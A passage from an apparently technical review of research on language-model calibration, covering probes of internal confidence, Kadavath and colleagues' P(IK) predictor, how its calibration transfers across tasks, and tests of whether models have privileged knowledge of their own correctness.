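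They trained linear probes on the model's activations to predict its accuracy and its stated confidence. A probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and moving along it raises the probe's prediction. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence on held-out questions, so the activations contained both quantities in a simple, linear form.

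Miao and Ungar compared the two probes' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity was below 0.04 at every layer. Random directions in such a large space are also nearly perpendicular, so the accuracy probe was about as closely related to the stated-confidence probe as to a random direction.

Comparing a single pair of directions could miss a connection, because different sets of weights can predict the same thing. Miao and Ungar therefore extracted ten directions for accuracy and ten for stated confidence. The average angle between the two sets was 76 to 80 degrees, close to the 79 degrees expected for random sets. After all ten accuracy directions were removed from the activations, the probe kept 96% to 99% of its ability to predict stated confidence.

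But the result depends on how they defined the directions. When they instead subtracted the average activations for low values from those for high values, the cosine similarity reached 0.26 with the confidence-only prompt and fell as low as −0.63 with a prompt that asked the model to rate its confidence and then solve the problem. Both prompts asked for the confidence before the model had written an answer, whereas GPT-3 stated its confidence afterwards. A model can't use an answer it hasn't yet produced, so the findings may not apply to Lin and colleagues' format.

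Miao and Ungar also showed that the unused information could improve calibration. They used the accuracy probe to estimate how likely the model was to solve each problem, then adjusted the model's activations so that it stated a similar confidence. On math problems, binned error fell from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama, from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen.

This indirectly supports Lin and colleagues' explanation. It shows that language models can represent their likely accuracy without expressing it, as Lin and colleagues supposed GPT-3 did before fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning connects that representation to what the model says. In a 2026 study, Guo and colleagues examined a model before and after training that rewarded calibrated confidence. They found changes mainly in the late layers, where the model converts its internal state into a stated number,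 and interpret this as the model getting better at translating a signal it already had. Neither study examined GPT-3, whose activations were not available to outside researchers.

### From calibration to honesty

Lin and colleagues connect their results to honesty, which they define as a model's ability to express in natural language everything it represents internally, without misrepresenting any of it. An honest model could report a mistaken or malign internal state, and people could then act on the warning. They acknowledge that calibration alone doesn't establish honesty, because a model could imitate a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs. But they think a model that is well calibrated on diverse questions after fine-tuning is unlikely to misrepresent its confidence. They also think the evidence of latent features supports the view that GPT-3 was expressing its own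 uncertainty.

The argument depends on good calibration across diverse questions, but GPT-3 was asked only short arithmetic problems, and its stated percentages were off by an average of 19 points on the Multiply-divide problems.

It also leaves out a way that a model could be calibrated without reporting an internal state. A model could learn from the training labels to estimate how often GPT-3 gets a certain kind of question right, as the teacher in the earlier example would. Its confidence would be useful and perhaps well calibrated, but it would be a prediction about GPT-3 that another model could also make. Kadavath and colleagues came closer to testing this by training two models to predict their own and each other's success.

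Even if the stated confidence did come from an internal signal, GPT-3 would fall short of Lin and colleagues' definition, which requires a model to be able to express everything it represents. On Multiply-divide, its token probabilities predicted correctness better than its written percentages did, so the percentages left out useful information that the model had. This incomplete reporting seems a less serious failure than deception.

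A model might also be honest but poorly calibrated, accurately reporting an internal confidence that is itself wrong. To investigate whether confidence has a role inside a model, researchers can check whether it predicts what the model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o and three other models multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option to decline. The confidence that the models stated in the first round helped predict which questions they would decline, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. Stated confidence was nevertheless worse than token probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

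In Gemma 3 27B, they also shifted the activations along a direction associated with confidence, which they had derived from token probabilities. The model declined 66.5% of questions at the strongest low-confidence setting and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. This is evidence that an internal confidence signal affects behavior, and the first result suggests that stated confidence reflects part of what guides the decision to decline. Lin and colleagues compared GPT-3's stated confidence only with whether its answers were correct. A similar experiment could have tested whether GPT-3 was more likely to decline questions on which it had stated low confidence.

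## Training a model to predict whether it will answer correctly

To decide whether to answer a question, a model needs to estimate its chance of being correct before it writes anything. Lin and colleagues had GPT-3 state its percentages after its answers, which was too late for that decision. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to make the estimate first. They used four Anthropic language models, with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters, that had previously been trained only to predict text.

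### Judging an answer without training

The first method requires no fine-tuning. The model answers a question at temperature 1, drawing each token at random according to its own probabilities. It then receives a second prompt with the question and that answer, and must label the answer (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)". The method is close to Lin and colleagues' indirect logit, except that the model has no training on graded answers.

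The questions came from TriviaQA, simple arithmetic, GSM8K (math word problems), HumanEval (programming tasks), and LAMBADA (filling in a missing word at the end of a passage). At first, the only guidance was a fixed prompt with six handwritten examples. The largest model then gave noticeably higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones, but they were poorly calibrated. They were typically close to 50%, and on arithmetic almost all were above 50%, whether the answer was right or wrong.

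A model's own answers may be especially hard for it to judge, because it only proposes answers that it already rates as plausible. In support of this, Kadavath and colleagues found that models of all sizes could more easily sort right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models.

Putting 20 graded examples from the same task in the prompt mainly improved calibration and did less for AUROC. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking whether one of them was correct also helped. In the paper's illustration, the question is who the third US president was. The samples include Thomas Jefferson twice and three other names once each, and the model has to judge "James Monroe". The repetition of Jefferson is a clue that Monroe is wrong. Showing the samples helped a lot on questions with short answers but less on programs and worked math solutions, perhaps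 because two long solutions are rarely similar enough to compare easily.

Both changes together gave the best Brier scores on every task, but the 20 examples came from the same test set as the questions. The good calibration therefore applies when graded answers to very similar questions are already available, which is an easier situation than the one Lin and colleagues created for GPT-3.

The researchers also sampled 200 answers per question and used how varied they were to predict whether the model could answer it. Varied answers would suggest guessing. On HumanEval this method worked less well as the models got larger, because the larger models wrote many different programs that all worked.

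### Thirty answers to each question

To estimate P(True), the model needs an answer to judge. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, which it must estimate from the question alone.

To produce training data, Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each TriviaQA question 30 times at temperature 1 and graded every answer. If 20 answers were right and 10 were wrong, the training set received 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" and 10 copies with the label "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the model to predict these labels by minimizing cross-entropy. For this question, if p is the model's output, the total loss is

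L(p) = −20 ln p − 10 ln(1 − p).

The total loss has slope −20/p + 10/(1 − p), which is zero when 20(1 − p) = 10p, or p = 2/3. The slope is negative below that point and positive above it, so the loss is lowest at p = 2/3. The average loss per label is 0.637 there, 0.693 at p = 0.5 and 0.838 at p = 0.9. With k right answers out of n, the same calculation gives p = k/n, so the best output is the share of the model's answers that were correct, even though none of the labels is a probability.

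A network can't set its output for each question separately, though. If it can't distinguish two questions, and the model always gets one right and the other wrong, the loss is lowest when it outputs 0.5 for both. Training therefore pushes the output toward calibration even where the model can't distinguish easy questions from hard ones. For a good AUROC, the output must depend on features of the questions that predict success.

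The labels improve on Lin and colleagues' sub-task averages because each question has its own success rate. They are still noisy, since when the true rate is 2/3, the share of correct answers among 30 has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Kadavath and colleagues found they needed unusually large batches, with 7,680 labels per training step, for the model to learn from labels like these.

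### What the success rate leaves out

Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the GPT-3 study, pointed out that P(IK) can be a poor measure of knowledge. Suppose a question asks for any composite number from 1 to 100. There are 74 of them, so a model that picked a number from that range at random would be right 74% of the time. Its correct P(IK) would be about 0.74 even if it didn't know what a composite number was.

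A value of 0.75 would be a good forecast, and would be enough for a user who only wants to know whether to rely on the next answer. But the name "I know" is misleading because it suggests knowledge, while the labels record only whether the model answered correctly, even if by luck.

The probability of a correct answer also depends on how the system picks its answers. Suppose 60% of a model's samples are right and the other 40% are scattered over many wrong answers. P(IK) should be 0.6, because it is the probability that a single random sample is right. A system that drew many samples and returned the most common answer would almost always be right on the same question.

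### A value head instead of a written percentage

Kadavath and colleagues got all their reported P(IK) results from a value head, a small output layer they added alongside the one that predicts text. They fine-tuned the whole model together with this layer. They applied the training loss only at the last token of the question and read the layer's estimate at the same token during testing. Because the layer produces an estimate at every token, they could also track how it changed over the course of a question.

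The value head is also why simple "I know" and "I don't know" labels work. It outputs a probability, whereas GPT-3 would have written only the more likely label if it had been trained to write right-or-wrong labels.

The researchers also tried training the model to write its confidence in words. They asked it "With what confidence could you answer this question?" and trained it to reply with 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. They hoped this training would help the model benefit greatly from a few examples in its prompt when it met an unfamiliar kind of question. Early experiments showed no major gains, so they dropped the approach, although they thought it worth returning to. Because they published no scores for it, the study is not evidence that models can write calibrated forecasts of their own success, nor is it good evidence that they can't.

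Later summaries don't always make this clear. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey by Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), discusses the study under verbalized uncertainty and describes it as using either the probability of tokens such as "True" or "IK", conditioned on the model's output, or written scores such as "30%" or "80%". This description fits P(True) but not P(IK), which comes from a separate layer before there is any output. It also presents the abandoned experiment as one of the study's methods. Another passage in the survey is more accurate. It describes a model trained to predict whether a free-form answer will be correct and notes that this was hard to generalize.

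The meaning of P(IK) has also changed. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) uses it for the measured share of correct answers among 20 samples. Kadavath and colleagues call that quantity the "ground truth" P(IK) and use it to check the prediction.

### From trivia to other tasks

On TriviaQA questions held out of training, P(IK) was very well calibrated for the larger models. To test how well this calibration carried over to other tasks, Kadavath and colleagues compared two versions of the 52-billion-parameter predictor, one trained only on TriviaQA and the other on TriviaQA, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python function completion. Neither version was trained on GSM8K problems.

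| Test questions | AUROC: trained on TriviaQA | AUROC: trained on four tasks | Brier score: trained on TriviaQA | Brier score: trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

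For these Brier scores, a question counts as known if more than half of the model's sampled answers were right, which is slightly different from the training target. If 20 of 30 answers are right, the question counts as 1, so even an ideal P(IK) of 2/3 has a penalty of (1 − 2/3)², or 0.11. A perfect forecaster of success rates would therefore not score 0, and small differences between Brier scores are weak evidence of differences in calibration.

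Arithmetic is the clearest case in which the predictor's ranking transferred but its calibration did not. After training on trivia, the predictor separated arithmetic questions the model could answer from those it could not with an AUROC of 0.928, compared with 0.864 on trivia, but its Brier score was worse on arithmetic. This is possible because AUROC does not depend on the overall level of the scores. Suppose a model can answer half the questions in a set, and the predictor gives 0.4 to each of those and 0.1 to each of the others. The AUROC is 1, but the Brier score is (0.36 + 0.01)/2, or about 0.19. The real predictor was also mostly underconfident outside trivia.

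A predictor's ranking of questions plausibly transfers to new tasks better than its probability levels do, because some signs of difficulty, such as large numbers or an obscure subject, probably mean much the same thing in many tasks. How often the model succeeds at a given level of difficulty varies by task, and the trivia labels contained no information about its success rate on arithmetic. The arithmetic questions were also easy to rank. They ranged from 4 plus 9 to 622 × 363 − 596, so a predictor could do well by using the size of the numbers and the operation.

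On LAMBADA, the predictor trained on trivia had an AUROC of only 0.606, and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time. Kadavath and colleagues explain that it gave nearly all the questions low values, which worsens the Brier score when the model knows many of the answers. For example, if the model knew 70% of them and the predictor always output 0.2, the Brier score would be 0.46.

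The paper doesn't explain why the values were so low, but the format may have been the cause. One of the LAMBADA passages it quotes ends with a phone message, "this is ____". The answer, Gloria, appears earlier in the passage, but a predictor trained only on trivia might treat the caller's name as a fact that the model couldn't have learned.

Training on four tasks brought the LAMBADA scores to 0.853 and 0.108. But LAMBADA was one of the four, so the predictor had graded examples of this kind of question and could learn how often the model answered them correctly. The improvement is evidence that the questions contained information about whether the model would succeed, but not that training on more tasks helps the predictor generalize. The same applies to the gains on arithmetic and Python.

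GSM8K is the only test of generalization for both predictors. The wider training raised AUROC on it from 0.624 to 0.752 and improved calibration overall, but the new predictor was overconfident, whereas the trivia predictor had been mostly underconfident. The arithmetic in the new predictor's training may be one cause. GSM8K problems contain similar numbers but require several steps of reasoning, so a predictor that had learned how often the model can add and multiply might overestimate how often it can solve them. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

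The Brier score of 0.121 on GSM8K looks better than it is, because the model failed at most of the problems. If it knew 10% of them, for example, always stating 10% would score 0.09. Kadavath and colleagues warn that the GSM8K scores are somewhat misleading for this reason. They don't give the share of known questions alongside the scores, so readers can't calculate what a constant prediction would have scored, although they can for Lin and colleagues' results.

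Larger predictors generally transferred better. When trained on trivia alone, AUROC tended to rise with model size on arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python functions.

### A later predictor trained on graded answers

The basic method is still in use. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) trained four recent models, three Qwen models and Kimi K2.6, to predict whether they would answer correctly. To study when a model has enough information to answer, they gave it each problem several times with different parts of the evidence. One dataset, MIMIC, contains emergency admissions, and the model chooses among four abdominal diseases. MedQA contains cases based on medical licensing exams, and the model names the diagnosis without being given options. MuSiQue contains questions that require facts from three separate paragraphs.

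The model answered each version of each problem ten times, and the share of correct answers became the label. The training sets were small, with 728 to 1,500 problem versions. Li and colleagues used the model's own reply instead of adding a value head. They asked it to reply with "A" if it had enough information to answer correctly or "S" if it should seek more. Its confidence is the probability of "A" divided by the combined probability of "A" and "S".

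The loss is still cross-entropy, since a label of 2/3 gives the same loss as averaging over 20 positive and 10 negative copies. Li and colleagues prove that the noise from using only ten answers doesn't move the best output away from the true success rate. They also prove that the mean squared gap between confidence and the true rate is at most half the amount by which the expected loss exceeds its minimum. For example, if the excess is 0.02, the mean squared gap is at most 0.01, so the typical error is 10 percentage points or less. The guarantee covers only the kinds of problems over which the loss is averaged.

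The next table gives their results for Qwen3.5-9B. "Rescaled" means Platt scaling, which fits a curve to the untrained model's confidence using the same labels. Like the correction that Chaudhry and colleagues applied to Gemini's scores, it can correct the level of confidence but can't reorder the answers, so AUROC stays the same.

| Dataset | Brier score: untrained | Brier score: rescaled | Brier score: trained | AUROC: untrained | AUROC: trained |
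|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 0.124 | 0.110 | 0.098 | 0.689 | 0.819 |
| MedQA | 0.268 | 0.134 | 0.107 | 0.746 | 0.815 |
| MuSiQue | 0.197 | 0.099 | 0.078 | 0.752 | 0.828 |

Training gave the best score in every row, but rescaling alone achieved more than four-fifths of the improvement in Brier score on MedQA and MuSiQue. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that the model learned something about which problems it could solve. This rise varied widely between models, and was 0.16 for Kimi K2.6 on MIMIC but only 0.01 for the smallest Qwen model on MedQA.

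These Brier scores aren't comparable with the ones for P(IK) above. Li and colleagues compare confidence with the share of ten answers that were correct, not with a yes-or-no outcome, which removes most of the penalty from chance. Their average on MedQA across the four models is 0.111. It would have been about 0.18 if they had scored each answer separately, going by their estimate of the sampling noise.

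Giving a model the same problem with different evidence tests whether its confidence changes with its chance of answering correctly, which overall calibration doesn't measure. Suppose a model solves a case 20% of the time without an X-ray and 80% of the time with it. If it states 50% both times, it is calibrated on average, but its confidence is useless for deciding whether to order the X-ray. In some of the MuSiQue questions, each fact leads to the next. When Qwen3.5-9B had the first two facts but not the third, it was right only 6% of the time. Its average confidence was 0.71 before training and 0.16 afterwards. Training for the same number of steps on complete evidence alone gave a worse Brier score on MuSiQue, 0.101 instead of 0.078.

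Li and colleagues also trained the Qwen3.5-9B predictor on one medical dataset and tested it on the other. When they trained it on MIMIC and tested it on MedQA, its AUROC was 0.779, between the untrained model's 0.746 and the 0.815 from training on MedQA itself. Its Brier score was 0.189, better than the untrained model's 0.268 but much worse than the 0.107 from training on MedQA. When they trained it on MedQA and tested it on MIMIC, AUROC rose from the untrained model's 0.689 to 0.746, but the Brier score worsened from 0.124 to 0.167.

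The cause was again the overall level of confidence. The model solved 84% of the MIMIC training cases but only 50% of the MedQA test cases, so the predictor trained on MIMIC was too confident on MedQA. The predictor trained on MedQA was too cautious on MIMIC. A uniform shift would have to be about 29 percentage points to explain the entire difference between 0.189 and 0.107, which is close to the 34-point difference in success rates. Four years after P(IK), with newer models and two datasets that both concern diagnosis, the predictor's confidence still largely reflected the success rate on its training questions.

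### When the model reasons before answering

Li and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning. Many current systems write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a prediction made from the question has to anticipate the result of reasoning the model hasn't yet done.

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on a model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it generated anything, to predict whether it would succeed. They tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on math problems, taking the most common of five answers to each and varying how long the model reasoned. From the low to the high reasoning setting, the share of problems it solved rose from 87% to 92%, but the probe's predictions got worse, with AUROC falling from 0.78 to 0.64.

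Some of the loss came from the probe's simplicity. A small nonlinear network reached 0.76 at the high setting, so the activations still held useful information that the linear probe missed. But the network did not help in a second test, where the target was the share of correct answers, as in P(IK). On a set of competition problems, the rank correlation between predictions and that share fell from 0.58 at the low setting to 0.40 at the high one for the linear probe, and from 0.44 to 0.11 for the network. Lugoloobi and colleagues had only five answers per problem from this model, so the shares were noisy, which limits how well any predictor could do.

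## Whether that prediction concerns the model or the question

A predictor could produce good values of P(IK) without any information about which answers a particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues note in a footnote that the model may only be learning how hard a question is in general. Language models mostly fail on the same obscure trivia, so a predictor of general difficulty would separate known from unknown TriviaQA questions quite well. It could also be well calibrated, because it would learn the model's overall success rate from the training labels.

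Telling whether a model's confidence reflects its own knowledge or only the question's difficulty requires two models that know different things. Suppose model A can answer question X but not Y, while model B can answer Y but not X. An estimate based only on difficulty ranks X and Y in the same order for both models, so the ranking must be wrong for one model. An estimate based on each model's own knowledge gives X the higher confidence for A and Y the higher confidence for B.

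Such a reversal still wouldn't show that a model can introspect. The training labels record which questions the model answered correctly, so a predictor could learn from them that A is strong on film and weak on geology. Anyone with A's results could learn the same thing. A second test is needed for what researchers call privileged access, which is information a model has about itself that an outside observer lacks. In this test, A and B both learn from A's results. If A has privileged access, it should predict its own performance better than B does.

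### Questions that only one model answered correctly

Kadavath and colleagues ran both tests on two models with 12 billion parameters and the same architecture. One was trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and the other on a single copy mixed with a larger collection of lower-quality web text. The researchers fine-tuned each model to predict its own success on TriviaQA.

The two models got many of the same test questions right, and on those questions the two explanations make the same prediction. The first test therefore used only the questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't.

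| Test questions | Mean P(IK) from A's predictor | Mean P(IK) from B's predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 650 answered correctly by A alone | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| 826 answered correctly by B alone | 0.408 | 0.477 |

A's average P(IK) is 0.055 higher on its own questions than on B's, and B's is 0.068 higher on its own than on A's. If P(IK) reflected only a difficulty shared by both models, both should have averaged higher on the same set of questions. P(IK) must therefore contain some information specific to each model.

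The gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the scores in each group varied as much as scores between 0 and 1 can, the standard error of each gap would be about 0.026, and both gaps are more than twice that.

These differences are small for practical purposes. Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25, which is a guess because the paper reports only the averages. A's predictor would give a random question from A's group a higher score than one from B's group about 56% of the time, and B's predictor would score the question from B's group higher about 58% of the time. For comparison, the 52-billion-parameter predictor had an AUROC of 0.864 on TriviaQA as a whole. Most of what such a predictor learns is evidently useful for both models.

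How much better a perfect predictor would do depends on how clearly the models differed. If A typically gave the right answer to its own questions in 60% of samples and B did so in 40%, the ideal scores would be 0.6 and 0.4, and a gap of 6 points would be almost a third of the 20-point maximum. If A always succeeded and B always failed, the maximum would be 100 points, and the same gap would be only 6% of it. The paper doesn't give the success rates for these two groups, but Kadavath and colleagues say that the gap leaves room for improvement.

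### Swapping the starting model

In the first test, A's and B's predictors differed in both their starting model and their training labels. To separate these factors in the second test, Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned both models on A's results and, separately, both on B's, producing four predictors. They tested each predictor on held-out results from the model that had supplied its training labels.

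| Starting model | Predicting A: AUROC | Predicting A: Brier score | Predicting B: AUROC | Predicting B: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8633 | 0.1491 | 0.8460 | 0.1582 |
| B | 0.8631 | 0.1497 | 0.8717 | 0.1443 |

If the models have privileged access to themselves, each should predict itself better than the other does. B did, but predictions of A were equally good whichever model the researchers started from. Kadavath and colleagues call the results "mixed but encouraging", and found much the same when they used only the questions on which the models differed.

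One way to read the four AUROC values is to assume that B is a better predictor in general, by g, and that any model gains s when it predicts itself. When the target is A, these effects oppose each other, so s − g = 0.0002. When the target is B, they add up, so s + g = 0.0257. Both s and g are then about 0.013. On this reading, models have an advantage in predicting themselves, but the A column hides it because B is better overall. The calculation assumes that the two effects add, and the paper gives no margins of error, so 0.013 is a very uncertain estimate.

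The models' training data may also explain the asymmetry. If A is the model trained only on the high-quality dataset, as the order of the paper's description suggests, then B's training data included all of A's, and B might recognize the facts A was likely to have learned. A was never trained on B's web text, so it would have more trouble predicting which web facts B had learned. This explanation depends on familiarity with the training material and doesn't require a model to have any special insight into itself.

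### What articles and hints change

Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether P(IK) changes when the prompt includes information that helps answer the question. The predictors had been trained on questions with no added context except examples showing the answer format. For "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", the 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18%. This rose to 78% when the researchers put before the question a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame that contains the answer in its first sentence.

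Adding the articles that come with TriviaQA's questions also raised P(IK) on average. Short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in a short article.

The researchers supplied worked solutions to GSM8K math problems as hints, cut off at different points. A complete hint includes the answer. In a problem about a class collecting points for a trip, for example, the hint shows the working for each child's total and ends with the 145 points the class still needs. P(IK) generally rose as the hint got longer, and it rose more consistently for the predictor trained on four tasks than for the one trained only on trivia.

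They then gave the four-task predictor two kinds of unhelpful hints. Wrong solutions that the 52-billion-parameter model had written for the same problem produced a lower P(IK) than good hints did, but still partly misled the predictor. Hints written for a different problem lowered P(IK).

Most of these results would also be expected if P(IK) measured how difficult a question is for anyone given the whole prompt. A question is easier with the relevant article at hand, and easier still if the article is short. Part of a correct solution helps most readers, and a page of irrelevant arithmetic may distract them. The tests are evidence against the idea that P(IK) only reflects how obscure the subject is, because adding an article raises P(IK) even though the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame remains just as obscure. The results with irrelevant hints also make it unlikely that P(IK) rises whenever the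 prompt contains more text.

The wrong solutions could in principle be better evidence of whether the prediction concerns the model or the question, because a weaker mathematician might copy a mistake that a good one would notice. A predictor with information about its own model should therefore give a low score when that model is likely to copy the mistake. But Kadavath and colleagues don't report how often the model solved the problems with each kind of hint, so readers can't compare the changes in P(IK) with changes in the model's success rate.

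A more decisive version of the test would give two models a fact that only one had already learned. If P(IK) reflects a model's own knowledge, it should rise for the model that lacked the fact and change little for the other, whereas it would rise for both if it reflects the question's general difficulty.

### The comparison repeated with newer models

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) repeated the swap with two larger models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama3-70B. Both models have the same number of layers and the same internal width, so fine-tuning should work similarly on them. Each model answered MMLU exam questions in its own words, and another model graded the answers. The researchers then fine-tuned both models as predictors, using about 10,000 graded results from each target, the model whose correctness was being predicted. Each predictor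 was given only the question and the target's name, and its confidence was the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether the target would answer correctly.

Xiao and colleagues emphasize the accuracy of the predictors' yes-or-no forecasts. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. These figures are not very informative, because Llama answers about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "yes" would do as well. The table below instead compares AUROC, which is more informative, for three pairs of models from their study and for the two models from 2022. The last column averages the advantage of self-prediction across both targets in a pair, which cancels out any general superiority of one predictor. Neither paper reports this average.

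| First model, second model | Predicting the first: itself, the other | Predicting the second: itself, the other | Average advantage of self-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B (2022) | 0.863, 0.863 | 0.872, 0.846 | 0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Llama3-70B | 0.763, 0.732 | 0.747, 0.753 | 0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B | 0.730, 0.737 | 0.728, 0.703 | 0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B | 0.719, 0.751 | 0.756, 0.714 | 0.005 |

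Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness, but their results look much like those that Kadavath and colleagues found encouraging. In every pair, one model predicts itself clearly better than the other model does, and the second model shows no such advantage. With about 3,500 test questions, each AUROC for the large models has a standard error of roughly 0.01, so an average advantage of 0.013 in one pair could be noise. The average advantage is positive in all four pairs, which is weak evidence of a real effect, but the effect would be tiny compared with what another model can learn from the same results.

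The predictor's strength mattered much more when its input included the target model's answer. Qwen then predicted Llama's correctness with an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.788 when Llama predicted its own. Xiao and colleagues attribute this gap to Qwen's better knowledge of the right answers, which is a good reason to run the test on questions alone, as Kadavath and colleagues did.

### Where the models disagree

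An average over all questions may hide privileged information, because models often get the same questions right and wrong. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. Any sign inside one model that it knows the answer is therefore also a good sign that the other model does.

Linear probes were trained on each model's activations at the end of the question to predict whether a target model would answer correctly. On the full TriviaQA test set, the probe trained on the target's own activations had no consistent advantage over the best probe trained on another model's activations. Its AUROC was 0.018 higher when the target was Gemma-2-9B, equal for Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.010 lower for both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B.

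Ashuach and colleagues also scored the same probes only on questions where the two models' results differed, much like the first test from 2022. This time the target's own activations did better for all four models, by 0.015 to 0.034. On competition mathematics they had no advantage even on these questions, plausibly because a math problem's difficulty can be judged from its text, whereas whether a model has stored a particular fact depends on its training. Consistent with this explanation, the advantage on factual questions appeared only after the early layers and grew toward the later ones.

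The advantage is less impressive in absolute terms. The published differences and percentages imply that the self-probes' AUROC on these TriviaQA questions, averaged over layers, was only about 0.48 to 0.57, so some were no better than guessing. Choosing the best layer raises this to about 0.53 to 0.61.

The test also disadvantages the other model's probe. The target got these questions wrong, so if the other model's activations indicate that it knows the answers, they are misleading about the target. Part of the gap may therefore come from this misleading signal rather than from a useful one in the target. Either signal would be specific to one model, so the result is still evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation for factual questions.

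These predictors all learned from graded results. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models, without training them this way, whether they could answer each question. They then compared two predictors of a model's success: its own forecasts, averaged over 20 attempts, and the share of all the models that had said yes. On general-knowledge questions, the group's share predicted Claude 3 Haiku's success better than Haiku's own forecasts did, with an AUROC of 0.750 compared with 0.622. For GPT-4o the gap was smaller, at 0.751 and 0.731. Averaging 20 models removes a good deal of noise, so a model's own forecasts could predict less well than the group's share and still contain some information specific to that model.

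## What the three studies share and how they differ

The table compares the three studies. The row on the strongest rival compares the trained signal with the alternative that performed best against it. The researchers didn't always emphasize this comparison.

| | Mielke and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Kadavath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | BlenderBot, 2.7 billion parameters | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | Anthropic models, 0.8 to 52 billion parameters |
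| Output | Worded hedge | Written percentage, or one of five names | Number from a value head, P(IK) |
| Source of the confidence | Separate calibrator, which selects a control token | The fine-tuned model's own text | Extra output layer on the fine-tuned model |
| Unit of the label | Single answer | Sub-task (100 questions) | Question (30 answers) |
| Tasks | Trivia | Arithmetic | Trivia, arithmetic, missing words, Python, math word problems |
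| Shift tested | None | New operations and a change in difficulty | From trivia to the other tasks |
| Strongest rival | BERT without BlenderBot's hidden states: log loss 0.164, against 0.165 | GPT-3's untrained answer logit: Brier score 0.104 on Multiply-divide, against 0.155 | A different model trained on the same results: AUROC 0.863 for model A, against 0.863 |
| Main result | Confident answers correct: 13.7% before, 38.9% after | Brier score 0.220 on Multi-answer, where the best constant scores 0.244 | AUROC 0.864 on trivia, 0.606 to 0.928 on other tasks after training on trivia |

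In each study, at least one alternative to the trained signal matched or beat it on some test. Kadavath and colleagues call the BlenderBot study perhaps the most similar work to their own and the GPT-3 study "quite similar".

All three studies took their training labels from the model's own record of right and wrong answers rather than from people's ratings of how hard the questions were. The labels therefore describe one particular model and go out of date when it improves. If a newer version of GPT-3 got 60% of a sub-task right instead of 20%, training it on the old labels would make it underconfident by 40 percentage points.

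The researchers also wanted the models to report their accuracy, not improve it. Lin and colleagues kept GPT-3's answers fixed, so any change in the scores must come from the stated confidence. Mielke and colleagues had less control because their rewriting model sometimes changed the answer along with the tone.

### What "calibrated" means in each study

Only GPT-3 wrote its own probability. BlenderBot expressed confidence according to a token that the calibrator selected, and Kadavath and colleagues' fine-tuned models produced P(IK) from a layer that has no effect on their text. If a user had asked one of these last models how sure it was, the reply would have come from the part that writes text, which nobody had trained to agree with P(IK).

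The probabilities also describe different things, because the researchers generated answers in different ways. Lin and colleagues used greedy decoding, and Mielke and colleagues used beam search. Both methods normally return the same answer each time, so the success rate on a single question is either 0 or 1. A confidence of 19% can therefore only be calibrated across a group of questions. Kadavath and colleagues sampled answers at random, so a model could get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. A P(IK) of 0.67 can be accurate for a single question if the model answers it correctly in 67% of attempts.

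A low calibration error is less impressive when a model is rarely right. BlenderBot got about 5% of its questions right, while GPT-3 got about 18% on Multiply-divide and 57% on Multi-answer. If binned error is the gap between accuracy and average confidence, always stating 0% confidence would give BlenderBot an error of only 0.05, but would give GPT-3 an error of 0.57 on Multi-answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes the extreme case of a model that always answers wrongly with 0% confidence and therefore has no calibration error.

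Averaging over bins can also hide problems. BlenderBot's calibrator had a binned error of 0.018, but its worst bin was off by 0.29, which barely affected the average because few answers fell into it. When Mielke and colleagues used two bins instead of twenty, split at the threshold for confident wording, the same calibrator had an error of 0.20, because most of its predictions were close to 0, far from the middle of such a wide bin.

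BlenderBot's calibration error of 0.018 and GPT-3's 0.164 on Multi-answer are not comparable, because the studies used different bins and the models differed in accuracy. Lin and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on unfamiliar questions, whereas Mielke and colleagues stayed within TriviaQA.

### Three labels for 10 × 10

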